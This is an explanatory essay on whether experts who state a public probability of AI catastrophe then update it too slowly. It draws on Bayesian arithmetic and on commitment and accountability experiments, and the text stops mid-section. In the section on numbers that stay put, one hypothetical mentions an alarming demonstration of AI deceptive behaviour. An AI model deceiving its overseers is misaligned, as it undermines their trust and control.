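# Whether stating public probabilities of AI catastrophe makes experts slower to update

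## Public probabilities of AI catastrophe and how to measure slow updating

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as forum shorthand among people worried about advanced AI and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and several prominent researchers began to warn publicly of the risk. Many AI researchers and company executives have since given figures, which range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

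These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

When experts become publicly associated with a probability of AI catastrophe, they can feel a need to defend it. Someone who announced 10% may therefore change their estimate less in response to new evidence a year later than if they had kept the figure private. Changing a probability in response to evidence is called updating. Testing whether publicity slows it requires a probability with a fixed meaning and a standard for how far it should move. Public p(doom) figures often lack a fixed meaning, and working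 out how far they should move takes some arithmetic.

### One label, several questions

Fortune (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, gave two estimates in the same podcast interview: a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The figures are consistent because "doom" covers more outcomes than a takeover with mass death. But if one journalist quoted the first in 2023 and another quoted the second in 2024, readers would wrongly think he had become much less worried.

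The outcomes people have in mind differ in kind as well as severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose meaningful influence over their future and any means of restoring it. Disempowerment need not start with a disaster, and humanity is not extinct if a small population survives. Someone who puts disempowerment at 60% and extinction at 5% could honestly give either number as their p(doom). A reader's comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives the example of two people who both expect disempowerment but conclude that they disagree about it because one gives a p(doom) of 90% and the other 5%.

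King's own list concerns time limits and conditions. A p(doom) may refer to death by AI within five to ten years or within 80 to 200. It may also be conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, or on superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The condition matters when tracking how someone's number changes. If a person gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, and catastrophe no chance otherwise, their unconditional figure is 10%. When AGI arrives, that figure should double, while the conditional one need not change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wants a further condition, on what people do about the danger. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he also points out that people with the same number may have very different pictures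 of how AI works.

Surveys reduce the ambiguity by giving every respondent the same wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI advances. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to that wording. The organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60% band. Most of that gap probably reflects who chose to attend, but the organisers also added a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development, offered bands instead of free numbers, and asked more than two years later. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart of figures from interviews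 and posts. These figures are far less uniform than survey answers, and the chart carries a warning against comparing them directly.

Comparisons between people are a smaller problem here, because measuring updating means comparing one person's probability at two dates. That comparison is informative only if the person answered the same question both times.

### An early statement of the worry

People concerned with AI risk encountered the idea that what people say can fix what they believe well before anyone was asking podcast guests for a p(doom). Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk described it in *Cached Selves*, posted in March 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning whose writers included people worried about advanced AI. *Cached Selves* argues that the brain builds its picture of what sort of person someone is partly from memories of what they have said, so someone who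 says X without obvious pressure is liable to believe X later, even if they were lying or only being polite.

The absence of pressure is an important part of the mechanism. People who speak freely can't attribute their words to a large reward, so they conclude that they must have meant them. Salamon and Rayhawk did not apply this to probabilities of catastrophe, but if they are right, people should be slower to revise a figure they volunteer in an essay than one an interviewer presses them to give.

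In 2009, Salamon and Rayhawk worried as much about people talking themselves into a belief as about people getting stuck in one. People who work for a cause talk to donors, recruits and colleagues, and Salamon and Rayhawk expected these people's beliefs to drift towards what their allies want to hear. They included their own circle in this, and the post gives the example of distrusting one's own "singularitarian impressions" after spending time with singularitarians, people who expect machine intelligence to transform the world.

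Among the remedies they listed were anonymity and what they called "social lines of retreat", which means avoiding claims that would be embarrassing to withdraw and telling people in advance that one often changes one's mind. These remedies fit the rest of the post a little awkwardly, because they address embarrassment in front of others, whereas a self-image can become fixed without an audience. The post in effect describes two motives. A consistency motive is the wish to agree with one's own earlier statements, whether or not anyone is watching. A reputation motive is the wish to look competent to others, which can lead people to stick to an earlier answer. If the consistency motive slows updating, a private commitment, such as writing a number in a notebook, should be enough to cause it. If the reputation motive does, the commitment should have to be public, so that others know whose number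 it is.

In *Cached Selves*, Salamon and Rayhawk based their case on social-psychology experiments about commitment. According to a 2021 note at the top of the post, most studies of priming, in which a chance cue sways a later judgment, had probably failed replication, though the note's author had not looked into this in depth. Commitment effects are a related but different finding, so failed priming studies would not refute them, but the note is a good reason to read the post as a hypothesis.

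### How far a number ought to move

Under-updating means moving a probability less than the evidence warrants by the person's own assumptions. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the warranted move, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose someone at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their odds should become 3 to 9, or 25%. If they stop at 15%, they have made a third of the update in percentage points. The logarithm of the odds is a better measure because a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to it at any starting probability. The natural log odds are −2.20 at 10%, −1.73 at 15% and −1.10 at 25%, so the person has moved 0.46 out of 1.10, or about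 42% of the way. They have treated evidence with a ratio of 3 as though the ratio were roughly 1.6.

This definition judges updating by the person's own assumptions. A sceptic who thinks a new model's abilities are equally likely with or without a coming catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they make no updating error by leaving their probability unchanged, even if the ratio itself is wrong. To show that someone under-updated, an observer needs to know their ratio, ideally from before the event, but hardly anyone who gives a public p(doom) also gives a ratio.

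There is a second constraint, on what people should expect of their own future numbers. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it in three lines from the rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the person's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. It must equal the present probability, so the expected revision is zero. In the example, suppose the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not, which gives the ratio of 3. Someone at 10% should then put a 24% chance on seeing the evidence and rising to 25%, and a 76% chance on not seeing it and falling to about 5.3%. Weighted by these chances, the rise and the fall cancel. Anyone who expects their probability to rise on average already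 has grounds for a higher number and should adopt it now.

The same holds for beliefs richer than a single probability. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) describes an analyst who is unsure of a success rate, with an estimate centred on one half, and who considers two trials. Two successes would raise the estimate to two thirds and two failures would lower it to one third, each with probability 30%; a split result would not change it. The average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still one half.

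A reasonable person can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision. Joe Carlsmith (2023) shows this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* with an example he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign a mile down will tell you so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being large enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8%. You should be 80% confident that in a mile you will see no sign and raise that probability to 10%. There is also a 20% chance that it will drop to zero, so its expected value is still 8%. Carlsmith thinks some views of AI work the same way. A person who considers AGI likely and catastrophe after AGI unlikely can expect to grow more worried for years as AGI approaches, and then less worried if it turns out well.

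A person should never give more than a 50% chance to their probability later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its growing tenfold. In the boat example, going from 8% to 10% is growth by a factor of 1.25, so its chance can be at most 1 divided by 1.25, or 80%, which is exactly the chance it has. A passenger who jumps to 50% on noticing the missing sign has either seen something else or had the wrong number before. Carlsmith suspects that his own earlier number was wrong. In a 2021 report he gave 5% to catastrophe by 2070 and 65% to the development of the relevant AI systems by then, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they were developed. On reflection, he expected that seeing such systems would frighten him much more than that, and he soon more than doubled the 5%.

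Carlsmith himself regards the change as only partly good updating. He allows that new evidence may have justified it, but he prefers to say that he was simply wrong before and should say "oops". This complicates any measurement of stubbornness, because a large revision can correct an old mistake, and the arithmetic above applies only if there was no mistake to correct. Carlsmith explicitly warns against letting an earlier figure keep a better one too low just to look like a proper Bayesian.

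For questions that resolve, researchers can also measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% for an event that does not happen scores 0.10 squared, or 0.01. Slow updating worsens the score only slightly. Someone who should be at 25% but stays at 15% will score 0.01 worse per question on average, so it takmany questions to distinguish that difference from luck. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction if extinction happened, and a forecast about 2070 can't be scored for decades, so researchers score nearer-term questions and hope that forecasters' updating habits carry over to the others.

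### Why a number that stays put proves little

An expert who gives 10% in two interviews a year apart may have updated correctly in between, even if the year was full of AI news. The news may have been weak evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the correct figure from 10% to just under 12%, and a person who speaks in round numbers will say 10% again. Or the year may have brought strong evidence in both directions. If an alarming demonstration of deceptive behaviour has a ratio of 3 and an unexpected success in controlling AI systems has a ratio of one third, an expert who updates fully on both will move from odds of 1 to 9, to 3 to 9, and back to 1 to 9, and the two interviews will show neither change.

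Because a p(doom) is noisy, the opposite error is also possible. Carlsmith reports that his concern swings from day to day with whichever considerations are salient. If he gave two interviews in different moods, the change in his answers would look like responsiveness to evidence.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to judge a series of probabilities without knowing the evidence or agreeing on likelihood ratios. It measures uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a forecaster goes from 10% to 2% in four equal steps, uncertainty falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, a drop of 0.07, but movement is only 0.0016. If movement falls short like this across many forecasts,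 under-reaction is a likely cause.

Augenblick and Rabin explain that one series of very small movements can never show that a forecaster is not a Bayesian. Some risks really do shrink gradually as time passes. A probability that never changes is even harder to fault, because it shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, and so satisfies the equality exactly until the question resolves. The method therefore needs many questions per person and preferably some known outcomes, and the public record of p(doom) has neither.

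Ordinary people, who have no public number to protect, don't necessarily update at the right speed either. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% too much movement on average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, both in an experiment and in market prices, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. An AI expert who moves too little after a startling result may only be showing this general tendency. To attribute this to publicity, one has to show that the expert moved less than a similar person who had kept quiet.

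### Commitment, reputation or selection

Suppose experts who had stated probabilities publicly did revise their estimates less than experts who hadn't. *Cached Selves* would attribute this to commitment, because people want to stay consistent with what they have said. On this account, an expert who has stated 10% comes to see themselves as someone who believes 10% and interprets later evidence to fit that belief, so their private estimate updates slowly along with their public one.

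According to the reputation account, experts may change their private opinion but be slow to change their public figure, because revising it would draw attention to a poor first answer. The main support for this in the AI-risk debate is testimony. Carlsmith suspects that the chief obstacles to changing one's mind fast enough are "embarrassment stuff, tribal stuff, status stuff", though he offers no measurement. King describes p(doom) as a badge of membership among people concerned with the risk, and Yudkowsky compares its social role to that of an astrological sign. If they are right, experts should resist revisions more in one direction than the other. Someone known for 90% could go to 95% without losing standing among allies, but a move to 60% would look like defection. A wish for consistency alone would discourage both moves.

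Selection could make experts who state public probabilities look slower to update even if publicity has no effect on them. People with firm views are more likely to speak publicly, and their views change less. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his p(doom), saying he was "not particularly confident in my answer", as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records. One refusal doesn't show what experts in general do, but if many unsure experts decline, the public record will consist mostly of people whose estimates would have changed little anyway. They may also be right to update slowly if they started with more information. The analyst in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* went from one half to two thirds after two successes. A second analyst with the same starting estimate, but ten times the weight of earlier information behind it, would reach only about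 52%. Both would be following Bayes' rule, but the second would look stubborn to anyone who didn't know how much each knew at the start.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign experts who have not yet published a probability to think about the question without recording an answer, write down a probability and seal it, or publish one under their own name. Random assignment would spread experts with firm views evenly across the groups, which removes selection effects. All the experts would then see the same evidence and privately give a new probability, and those who had published would also give one publicly.

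If writing down a probability is enough to slow updating, the sealed group's confidential estimates will change more slowly than those of the group that recorded nothing. If reputation is the cause, the publishers' confidential estimates will change as quickly as everyone else's, and only their public ones will lag. If the publishers' confidential estimates change more slowly than the sealed group's, that would be evidence that an audience alters the belief itself, beyond the effect of writing. If all three groups update at the same rate, selection becomes the best explanation for any slow updating among experts who choose to speak publicly. Asking everyone for a starting estimate would commit everyone, so the group that recorded nothing can't be asked for one, and the comparison has to use group averages.

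Nobody appears to have run this experiment on AI experts. A simpler alternative would be to ask each expert the same question confidentially and publicly in the same week. A gap between the two answers would suggest that concern for reputation affects what experts say in public. But the comparison could not show whether an expert's private belief had become firmer after a public statement or had always been firm.

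## Laboratory experiments on committing to a first answer

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked students to judge the lengths of lines. Some students kept their first answer in their heads, others wrote it down privately, and others signed it and handed it in. They then saw other people give wrong answers. More than fifty years later, University of Bonn economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann ran related experiments in which the later information was helpful, so people who stuck to a first answer lost money. In both studies, people who had committed to an answer changed it less. It is less clear how much having an audience contributed.

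### Lines, sheets and erasable pads

Deutsch and Gerard borrowed their task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. A person sees a line and says which of three other lines has the same length. People almost never make a mistake when they do this alone. But in Asch's version, the other people in the room secretly work for the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 judgments they all give the same wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard put 101 psychology students through two series of 18 judgments, one with the lines in view and one from memory, so each student had 24 chances to adopt the others' wrong answer.

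Some students sat face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while lights controlled by an assistant showed what the students believed were three other people's choices. Deutsch and Gerard called this the anonymous setting, although questionnaires later showed that many students had not realised how anonymous they were.

In both settings, some students wrote nothing before seeing the others' answers. A second group first wrote each answer on a sheet, which they were told not to sign and were told nobody would collect. A third group signed their sheets, knowing that the experimenter would take them after each series. In the anonymous setting, a fourth group wrote on a Magic Pad, which goes blank when the user lifts its plastic cover. These students wrote an answer, saw the others' choices, gave their own final answer and then erased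 what they had written.

The mean number of errors per student in the direction of the majority, out of a possible 24, was as follows:

| Setting | Nothing written | Erasable pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet, handed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Face to face | 7.08 | not tried | 1.67 | 2.52 |

In the anonymous setting, students who wrote nothing followed the majority about 25% of the time. Those who wrote their answers on a sheet did so about 6% of the time, whether or not they signed it. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

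Signing their answer sheets did not make students resist the majority more, though it should have if people stick to an answer because others know it is theirs. Face to face, students with signed sheets made more errors than students with unsigned sheets, and the difference was statistically significant. Deutsch and Gerard had predicted the opposite, expecting pressure from others to stand by one's answer to add to the pressure people put on themselves. They did not discuss the face-to-face reversal.

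They had a "hunch" that writing in ink on the unsigned sheets left students feeling that somebody could see what they had written, so those sheets worked like a public commitment. Students wiped the pad themselves, so they had no reason to feel this about it. If the hunch is right, only the pad shows the effect of a private commitment. The pad cut errors by 2.02, compared with 4.54 for the signed sheet, so private writing would account for a little under half of the signed sheet's effect.

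But Deutsch and Gerard arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the pad differed from the sheet in other ways. Erasing each answer may have made it feel provisional, and the sheet built up a column of answers that a student could look back over. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since both groups could still see their first answer when they gave their final one. The safest reading is that a temporary private note made people somewhat more resistant and a lasting one made them much more so. A p(doom) in a private notebook is lasting but unseen, so it is more like the unsigned sheet than the pad.

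### When sticking to an answer is a good thing

The students who kept their first answers were right because the experimenters had arranged for everyone else to be wrong, so it is hard to call their resistance under-updating. Agreement among three people on an easy question is normally good evidence, and Deutsch and Gerard remarked that someone with their eyes shut could safely stake their life on it. They distinguished informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which people want to meet others' expectations. Writing down an answer could have protected students from either, and we can't tell which from the number of errors.

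Writing down a p(doom) would help protect an expert from normative influence. A dated number would make it easier to notice, and perhaps resist, the drift towards allies' views that Salamon and Rayhawk feared. Deutsch and Gerard similarly thought groups could use social pressure to support independent judgment, by expecting members to stand by what they had seen.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that loyalty to a group can have a strong effect. They told 15 students in the anonymous setting that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Despite this incentive, the students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice the average for students who were not in a team. Seven of the 15 said, unprompted, that they had felt an obligation to the others. None of these teams were asked to write down a first answer, so the experiment does not show how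 commitment affects people who also feel loyal to a group. This limits what it can tell us about AI experts, who often give a p(doom) as members of a community with views on the matter.

Asch's basic result has held up fairly well. *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two successful ones. Ušto and colleagues (2019) found that people in Bosnia and Herzegovina followed the majority on 35.4% of the critical judgments, and Franzen and Mader (2023) found an error rate of 33%. Neuroscience News reports that Franzen and Mader's rate fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers, and that they found 38% conformity for political opinions. However, Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes a 1980 British replication by Perrin and Spencer that found almost no conformity.

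All of these researchers repeated the part of the experiment in which people give way to a majority. No replication of the part that used sheets and pads appears to have been recorded, so the results on commitment come only from 86 students at one university in the 1950s.

### Peas in a bowl

Robert Cialdini popularised a general version of the idea in his book *Influence* (1984). His consistency principle holds that people who have made a choice or taken a stand feel pressure to live up to it. One reason he gave is that others associate consistency with "personal and intellectual strength" and inconsistency with confusion or worse. In their 2011 working paper *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann turned this into an economic model and tested it on students in Bonn.

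In the experiment closest to the situation of someone with a published p(doom), 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. An estimate within 5% of the truth earned €10, and each further 5 percentage points of error cost 50 cents. The 28 people in the commitment group each wrote down an estimate, and the experimenter came round to record it. They then received a hint that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615 and that such averages were often close to the truth. They could now revise their estimates, and only the final one counted for payment. The other 26 people looked at the bowl for about as long but gave no estimate until they had read the hint.

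The people who had committed themselves made less use of the hint. Their final estimates were on average 464 further from it than the comparison group's, and 512 further from the truth. About 54% of the comparison group ended within 300 of the hint, compared with 28% of the commitment group. Better knowledge does not explain the difference, because only five of the 28 committed people had made a first estimate closer to the true number, 3,000, than the hint was. The extra error of 512 was about 17% of the true number, so it cost the average person roughly €1.50.

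The statistical evidence is mixed. Falk and Zimmermann used two tests to compare the two groups' distances from the hint. A regression, which compares averages, gave a p-value below 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 2% of the time if commitment had no effect. A rank test, which gives extreme answers less influence, gave a p-value below 0.07, but researchers usually require one below 0.05. Final estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800, so a few extreme ones may have widened the gap between the averages. The evidence is stronger for distance from the truth, with p-values below 0.01 and 0.03.

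A larger problem is that Falk and Zimmermann assume the comparison group had also settled on a number before seeing the hint and simply had not said it. Some of them may have looked at the bowl, formed only a vague impression of "a few thousand" and waited. They could then adopt 2,615 without changing their minds. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from having an estimate, rather than from stating it. Among AI experts, the corresponding comparison would be between people who have worked out a p(doom) and people who never have, rather than between those who have shared theirs and those who have kept it private.

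Everyone who wrote down an early estimate also knew that the experimenter had seen it, so the result does not show whether a sealed estimate would have had the same effect. Falk and Zimmermann address another objection, that people who had to give an early estimate might have tried harder and so been right to trust it. If so, their final estimates should have been more accurate than the comparison group's, but they were less accurate.

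### Commitment or anchoring

Some of the effect might also come from anchoring, in which a number someone has just considered pulls their later estimates towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) generated a random number between 0 and 100, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was larger, and then asked them to estimate the number of countries. Their estimates leaned towards the random number. The participants had no reason to defend that number, since it was not theirs, whereas people who go back on a commitment contradict their own earlier statement.

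Falk and Zimmermann say that anchoring can't explain their findings. This is convincing for their letter-counting experiment, where everyone gave a first estimate and only the rewards differed, but less convincing for their experiment with peas. There, only the commitment group had written a number down, and that number could have acted as an anchor even if nobody wanted to be consistent with it. A third group that had to consider a stranger's estimate before seeing the hint would have helped to separate anchoring from the desire to be consistent.

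If an anchor is what slows updating, any figure experts have been thinking about should hold them back, including a colleague's, and anonymity would not help. Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that anchoring is not the whole explanation, because students had the same answer in front of them when they decided, whether it was on the pad or the sheet, yet the two had very different effects.

Falk and Zimmermann also showed that a first statement can affect later behavior even if the person doesn't care much about it. In one experiment, 32 students filled in a questionnaire that included a question about how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity. They answered €4.27 on average. When the experimenters then gave them a real €15 to divide, they donated an average of €5.38, and about two thirds gave exactly the amount they had named. Another 32 students, whose questionnaire left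 out the question, donated €7.63 on average. Answering the hypothetical question therefore seems to have reduced donations by about 30%. Many p(doom)s also start as quick replies to an interviewer. As with the peas, though, anchoring would produce a similar result.

Falk and Zimmermann asked 95 students whether a murderer should spend the rest of his life in prison. About 92% agreed, compared with 68% of students who had first answered whether everybody, even a dangerous criminal, deserves a second chance. Falk and Zimmermann attribute the difference to students wanting to be consistent with their first answer. But the first question also reminded students of an argument for mercy, which could have swayed people who never endorsed it.

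Survey researchers often ask for people's beliefs both before and after giving them information, so the first answer could distort the second. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) and Clifford and colleagues (2021) looked for such distortions in survey experiments and found evidence that they may not matter much. This does not contradict the Bonn results, because an answer in an anonymous survey is a weak commitment. But it does suggest that simply having given a number before can have little effect.

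### Paying people to look consistent

The letter-counting experiment isolates the effect of reputation better than the pea experiment does. Falk and Zimmermann showed participants two texts, each for 60 seconds, and asked them to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared. Both texts contained 233. Participants knew the counts were the same but not what the count was, and they got no feedback between the two estimates.

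Seventy-two people did this task for money, with no further stage. Another 64 did it knowing that someone would then choose between them and a rival for a third estimation task, and that the person chosen would receive €10. The 32 choosers would earn more if they picked a good estimator, but they could see only the gap between each candidate's two estimates.

Three quarters of the choosers picked the candidate whose estimates differed less. Candidates whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31. The candidates had anticipated this preference. Their estimates differed by an average of 17.3, compared with 53.8 among people who were not up for selection, and this contrast was significant on every test.

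The choosers' rule would have worked if the candidates had not known about it. Among the 72 people without a chooser, those with smaller gaps were more accurate, and the correlation between gap and total error was 0.43. Among the candidates, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero because bad estimators had learned to repeat themselves. A steady p(doom) could likewise become a poor guide to expertise if journalists or funders treated steadiness as a sign of it.

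Both groups had given a first number and both might have wanted to be consistent for its own sake, so neither anchoring nor a private consistency motive explains the difference between them. But the experiment gave candidates no evidence against their first answers. They estimated the same unchanged quantity twice, so giving similar answers was sensible. They also had €10 at stake in how they appeared to their audience, while each estimate could earn them at most €5. The audience had only the estimates to judge them by, whereas people who follow an AI researcher can usually read the researcher's arguments too.

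### The condition for sticking to a first answer

In Falk and Zimmermann's model, a person answers the same Red-or-Blue question twice in front of an audience. The audience knows that a proportion α of people are "strong", meaning they know the right answer for certain. The rest are "weak". They start with no idea which answer is right and receive a private clue before each answer. The first clue is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, where p₂ is at least as high as p₁.

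A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. People also lose β times the probability that the audience assigns to their being weak, where β is the weight they put on their reputation. If β is 1, they gain as much from the audience being sure they are strong, rather than sure they are weak, as from being right.

Suppose a weak person's first clue pointed to Red and they said Red, but their second clue points to Blue. Let l be the probability that they now give to Red. By Bayes' rule,

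l = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

which is never more than one half. If everyone who started with Red stays with it, an audience that hears Red twice learns nothing, and continues to give a probability of 1 − α to the person's being weak. Falk and Zimmermann assume that the audience takes anyone who switches to be weak for certain. The value of each choice is then

staying with Red: l − β(1 − α)

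switching to Blue: (1 − l) − β

Staying is at least as good as switching when

α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

The left side is the reputation the person would lose by switching answers, and the right side is how much switching would raise their chance of being right.

With clues of strength 0.6 and then 0.75, l is 0.15 divided by 0.45, or 1/3, and the right side is also 1/3. If half of all people are strong (α = 0.5), a reputation weight of 2/3 is enough to keep the person on Red, even though they privately think Blue is twice as likely. A stronger second clue raises the weight needed. At a strength of 0.9, l falls to 1/7 and the required weight rises to about 1.43.

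The audience's expectations also matter. If the audience believes that only one person in ten is strong, the weight needed in the original example rises from 2/3 to 3.3, because someone the audience already considers weak has little reputation to lose. If the model carries over to p(doom), an expert should find it easier to revise an estimate in front of an audience that regards all such numbers as rough guesses than one that expects the expert to know.

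In the pea experiment the experimenter also knew the hint, and Falk and Zimmermann derive a separate condition for evidence that the audience can see. When this public evidence favours Blue, a person who insists on Red looks less likely to be one of those who know. In the example above, the audience's probability that this person is strong falls from 0.5 to about 0.36. Staying with Red then protects less reputation, so it is worthwhile only if the weight on reputation is at least about 0.93, instead of 0.67. Much of the evidence about AI, such as the release of a new model, is public. The reputation motive should be stronger when an expert's reason for changing their mind is something only they have seen, or a flaw they have noticed in their own reasoning.

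Falk and Zimmermann prove that no equilibrium of this kind exists in which people who have not yet said anything ignore the public hint. An audience that hears only one answer cannot tell whether the speaker changed their mind, because someone who says Blue might have known it all along.

The condition shows when stubbornness can sustain itself, not that it will occur. It also depends on the assumption that only weak people ever switch, which is reasonable in the model because strong people know the answer from the start. But even the best forecasters don't know from the start whether AI will cause a catastrophe and have to learn as they go. If an audience thinks that better forecasters learn faster, changing their mind may improve a forecaster's reputation.

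Falk and Zimmermann's model assumes that the right answer stays the same. They write that when circumstances have visibly changed, sticking to an old position is no sign of strength and can look rigid or stupid. This is why politicians who change their minds take trouble to explain what has changed. An AI expert who moves from 10% to 30% the week after a startling new system appears has an explanation that most people will accept. It is harder to make the same move in a quiet month, after deciding, as Carlsmith did, that the earlier number was wrong.

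### Consistency without an audience

In their 2011 working paper, Falk and Zimmermann noted that the audience in their model could be the person themselves, who remembers what they said better than why they said it and judges their own character accordingly. Salamon and Rayhawk had proposed almost the same mechanism two years earlier. But Falk and Zimmermann put most of the emphasis on reputation, and wrote that they expected observers to create a particularly strong desire to appear consistent.

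Falk and Zimmermann later published the two lines of work separately, with different explanations. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), they kept the explanation based on reputation. They reported that consistency is associated with skill, that others value it for that reason, and that people act consistently as a result. In *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), they again found that people who wrote down an estimate before receiving further information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs. This time they also investigated the cause, and concluded that "an internal desire to act consistently" explains the effect well.

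This is a considerable change from 2011. If the internal desire is enough, an expert who privately writes down a p(doom) of 10% has already made the number harder to revise, and publishing it may add little. Deutsch and Gerard's results with unsigned sheets suggest the same. The letter-counting experiment shows that an audience can add a great deal, but that audience paid participants for consistency.

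Experiments on perception also suggest that even a private judgment can make people less sensitive to later information. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman and colleagues, 2015), people estimated the average of a sequence of numbers. On some trials they had to judge halfway through whether the average so far was above or below 50. Making that choice left their final estimates less accurate. In a second experiment, which used visual evidence, making an early choice made people less likely to revise a decision.

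Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed the number data, from 20 people, and data from an experiment in which 10 people judged the direction of moving dots. In both tasks, people who had just made a choice gave less weight to the second half of the evidence and more to the first. When they had only pressed a key to continue, they gave the later evidence more weight than the earlier. People who discounted the later evidence most also tended to favour evidence that agreed with their choice.

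Talluri and colleagues found that final estimates followed the true average about equally well with and without a choice, although Bronfman and colleagues reported lower accuracy after a choice in the same number task. The choice may have mostly shifted attention from later to earlier evidence. The task took seconds and participants had no reputation at stake, so it only loosely resembles a researcher considering a year of AI news. Participants also committed themselves to one side of a line, which people do when they call themselves doomers or sceptics but not necessarily when they say "10%".

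*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022) describes an experiment in which people made a perceptual choice and could then gather more information before deciding whether to revise it. They looked more at the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and were more likely to stay with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what people saw. The pea experiment could not have detected this bias because everyone received the same hint. AI experts choose which papers to read and whom to talk to, so they might update correctly on everything they read but read mostly what supports the probability they stated.

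Confidence made the bias worse, so the effects of commitment and strength of belief are hard to separate, even in an experiment. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), 97 of 118 participants agreed that the more confident they were in an initial belief, the less they should respond to new information. That is correct if the confidence comes from having more information. But writing an answer down may also make people more confident in it without telling them anything new. They would then update too little while believing that they were following the correct rule.

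## Tetlock's studies of accountability and scored forecasts

The choosers in Falk and Zimmermann's letter-counting experiment rewarded people for giving the same answer twice. Other audiences want good reasons or accurate forecasts. Since the early 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people respond to such audiences, first in the laboratory, then among political experts, and later in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. He and his colleagues found that expecting to have to justify a judgment can make people either more self-critical or more defensive. The effect depends largely on whether they have already taken a position and on what they think the audience wants.

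### Before and after taking a position

In this research, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's judgment to others. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied its effects on 325 people. Participants rated four policies (affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and tuition charges at the University of California) on scales such as unfair to fair. They also wrote down their thoughts about each policy, some before giving their ratings and others afterwards.

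One group expected all their answers to remain anonymous. The rest expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

Two scorers then rated the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and a 5 required some account of how such considerations fit together. The average scores were as follows:

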